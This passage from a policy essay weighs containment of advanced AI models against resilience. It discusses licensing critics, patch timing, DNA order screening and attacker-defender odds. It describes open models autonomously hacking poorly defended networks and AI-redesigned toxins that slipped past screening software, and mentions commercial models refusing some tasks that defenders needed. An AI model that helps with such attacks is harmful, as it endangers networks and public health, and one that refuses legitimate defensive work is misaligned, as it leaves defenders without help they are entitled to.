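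Other critics worry that containment would concentrate power. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance would leave the most capable models with governments and a few large companies. He warned that everyone else would have limited access at best and be much less able to resist an abuse of power. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development.

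In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that limiting the number of AI developers can make society more fragile. If people all depend on the same few models, a single flaw can affect everyone. They also doubt that governments could enforce the limits for long, because the cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling.

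Supporters of control have a good answer for large data centres. A chip registry records who owns the hardware without recording what anyone types, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would not restrict small training runs. AI development is also already concentrated in the few companies that can afford to train a leading model. Inspections would give those companies at least some outside scrutiny, though this answer is weaker if the same companies help write the rules.

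Bostrom responds to the concern about abuse of power by arguing that a well-designed system built in a calm period might prevent a frightened government from building a worse one after a disaster. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use the system, and showing officials only the information they need. These safeguards would make casual abuse harder, but they depend on the bodies staying independent, and a government that wanted to misuse the system would have a strong reason to take over those bodies.

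Supporters can also point out that a legislature can repeal a surveillance law, an option that doesn't exist once a model has been published. But in practice, agencies rarely give up powers they have come to rely on, and Bostrom himself quotes a warning that such a system would be difficult to dismantle. The replies also do little to address the risk to people with home computers, because software that can search every laptop for a forbidden model can also search it for a protester's contacts.

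### Preparing for models that nobody can contain

The alternative to containment is resilience, which means limiting the harm done by AI systems that nobody has stopped. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to plan for a world in which everyone has the equivalent of Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

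He is probably right that governments can't win it permanently, but they can delay the spread of a model, and resilience works much better with some delay. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel therefore treat resilience, better safeguards and common standards for releasing weights as three policies that support each other. They want AI safety institutes to exchange information with specialist agencies, so that experts on chemical weapons, for example, learn early what new models can do and help to test them. The plan is sensible, but they don't measure how much it would help.

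#### Patching during the head start

The best open-weight models are about four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Defenders who get early access to a closed model, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos 5, can use those months to find and fix flaws.

Suppose the head start is six months and it takes two months to find a flaw and write a patch, leaving four months to install it. If half of the remaining vulnerable computers get the patch every month, about 6% are still vulnerable when the open models catch up. If it takes three months to halve the number of vulnerable computers, about 40% are still vulnerable. Attackers may not wait for a better model, because they can study a published patch to learn where the flaw was.

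The WannaCry ransomware attack on Britain's National Health Service shows the harm that slow installation can do. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw WannaCry exploited in March 2017, two months before the attack. The National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts. All the infected organisations had Windows computers that were either unpatched or too old for normal support.

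AI can help with the earlier stages. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws on their own. The organisers had put 70 artificial flaws into widely used open-source software. The systems found 54 and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws.

Someone still has to review these repairs, and volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software in their spare time. OpenAI has started a project called Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits to help them. A small hospital will never be on a list of trusted partners for a new model, but it can benefit if those partners fix software it uses and the fixes install automatically.

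#### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

A defender has to protect every entrance because an attacker needs only one. But an attacker who gets in usually has many more steps to complete, and can fail or be noticed at each one. For example, UK AISI uses a 32-step network attack as a test. An attacker with a 95% chance of success at each step has about a 19% chance of completing all 32. Defences that lower the success rate to 90% per step reduce that to about 3%. The attacker can try again elsewhere, though, and AI makes each attempt cheaper.

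Evidence from real use suggests that AI models help both defenders and attackers. The DARPA contest showed that defenders can find and repair flaws cheaply. Wide access also helps defenders during an attack, since commercial models refused some of the tasks that Hugging Face's defenders needed in July. But the hacker in Addis Ababa often gave the models only vague instructions, and they found weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. Uren says he could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, a model that runs on a user's own computer.

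Nobody seems to have measured the net effect of wide access. Large software companies most likely gain, because they can test their code before release and send customers fixes automatically. Organisations with old equipment and few technical staff probably lose, since Kimi K3 can already attack small, poorly defended networks on its own.

Kurzweil used computer viruses as his main evidence that defences can keep up. In 2000 he put their damage at far less than a thousandth of the benefit people got from computers and networks, though he gave no calculation. The internet has survived a quarter of a century of malware since then, which supports his view. But he recognised that biology would be harder, because developers of new medicines have to test them and get approval, while terrorists don't have to do either.

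#### Screening DNA orders

Defenders in biology can act before an attack by controlling a material the attacker needs. Someone who wants to make a virus from an AI's instructions may have to buy custom DNA from a company. The company can compare the order with the DNA of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This works whichever AI model the customer used, without anyone having to monitor the model. Bostrom suggests going further and having a few closely monitored companies make all custom DNA, instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it.

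Current screening is much weaker than that. Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested it by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Many countries also don't require suppliers to screen.

Better screening is possible, however. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them. They gave defenders early access by telling the software's developers before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. A patient attacker might still find a supplier that had not installed the update.

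### Where resilience is weakest

Resilience does little for children whose images offenders use to make abuse material. Charities and websites can remove copies only after the child has been harmed, and no software patch can stop an image generator from using someone's face. Finding and punishing the people who make and sell the material matters more in these cases.

Power stations, factories and hospitals also have machines that stay in use for decades. Some run software that its maker no longer updates, and installing a patch may mean stopping the machine. Owners can disconnect such equipment from the internet or protect it in other ways, but they may need years to replace it, so a head start of a few months would not be enough.

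Fraud is more manageable because banks can delay suspicious payments and sometimes recover the money, but some victims send money that nobody can trace.

A new pathogen would be the hardest case. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine that December. This was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but the virus had already spread around the world. Vaccines have to go through trials, factories and clinics, so they can't reach people overnight the way a software patch can reach millions of computers.

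Stocks of protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and early detection would limit the damage from a biological attack even if nobody knew which AI model the attacker used. There would still be a strong case for controlling specialised biological models before release and for screening DNA orders strictly. Both measures are much narrower than monitoring everyone who owns a computer.

Resilience could also fail if AI progresses too quickly. If open-weight developers took only weeks to match a jump in hacking ability like the one in April 2026, defenders would lose most of the time they need to install patches. A government that relies on resilience therefore has a reason to keep the most capable weights secure, even if it expects other developers to catch up eventually.
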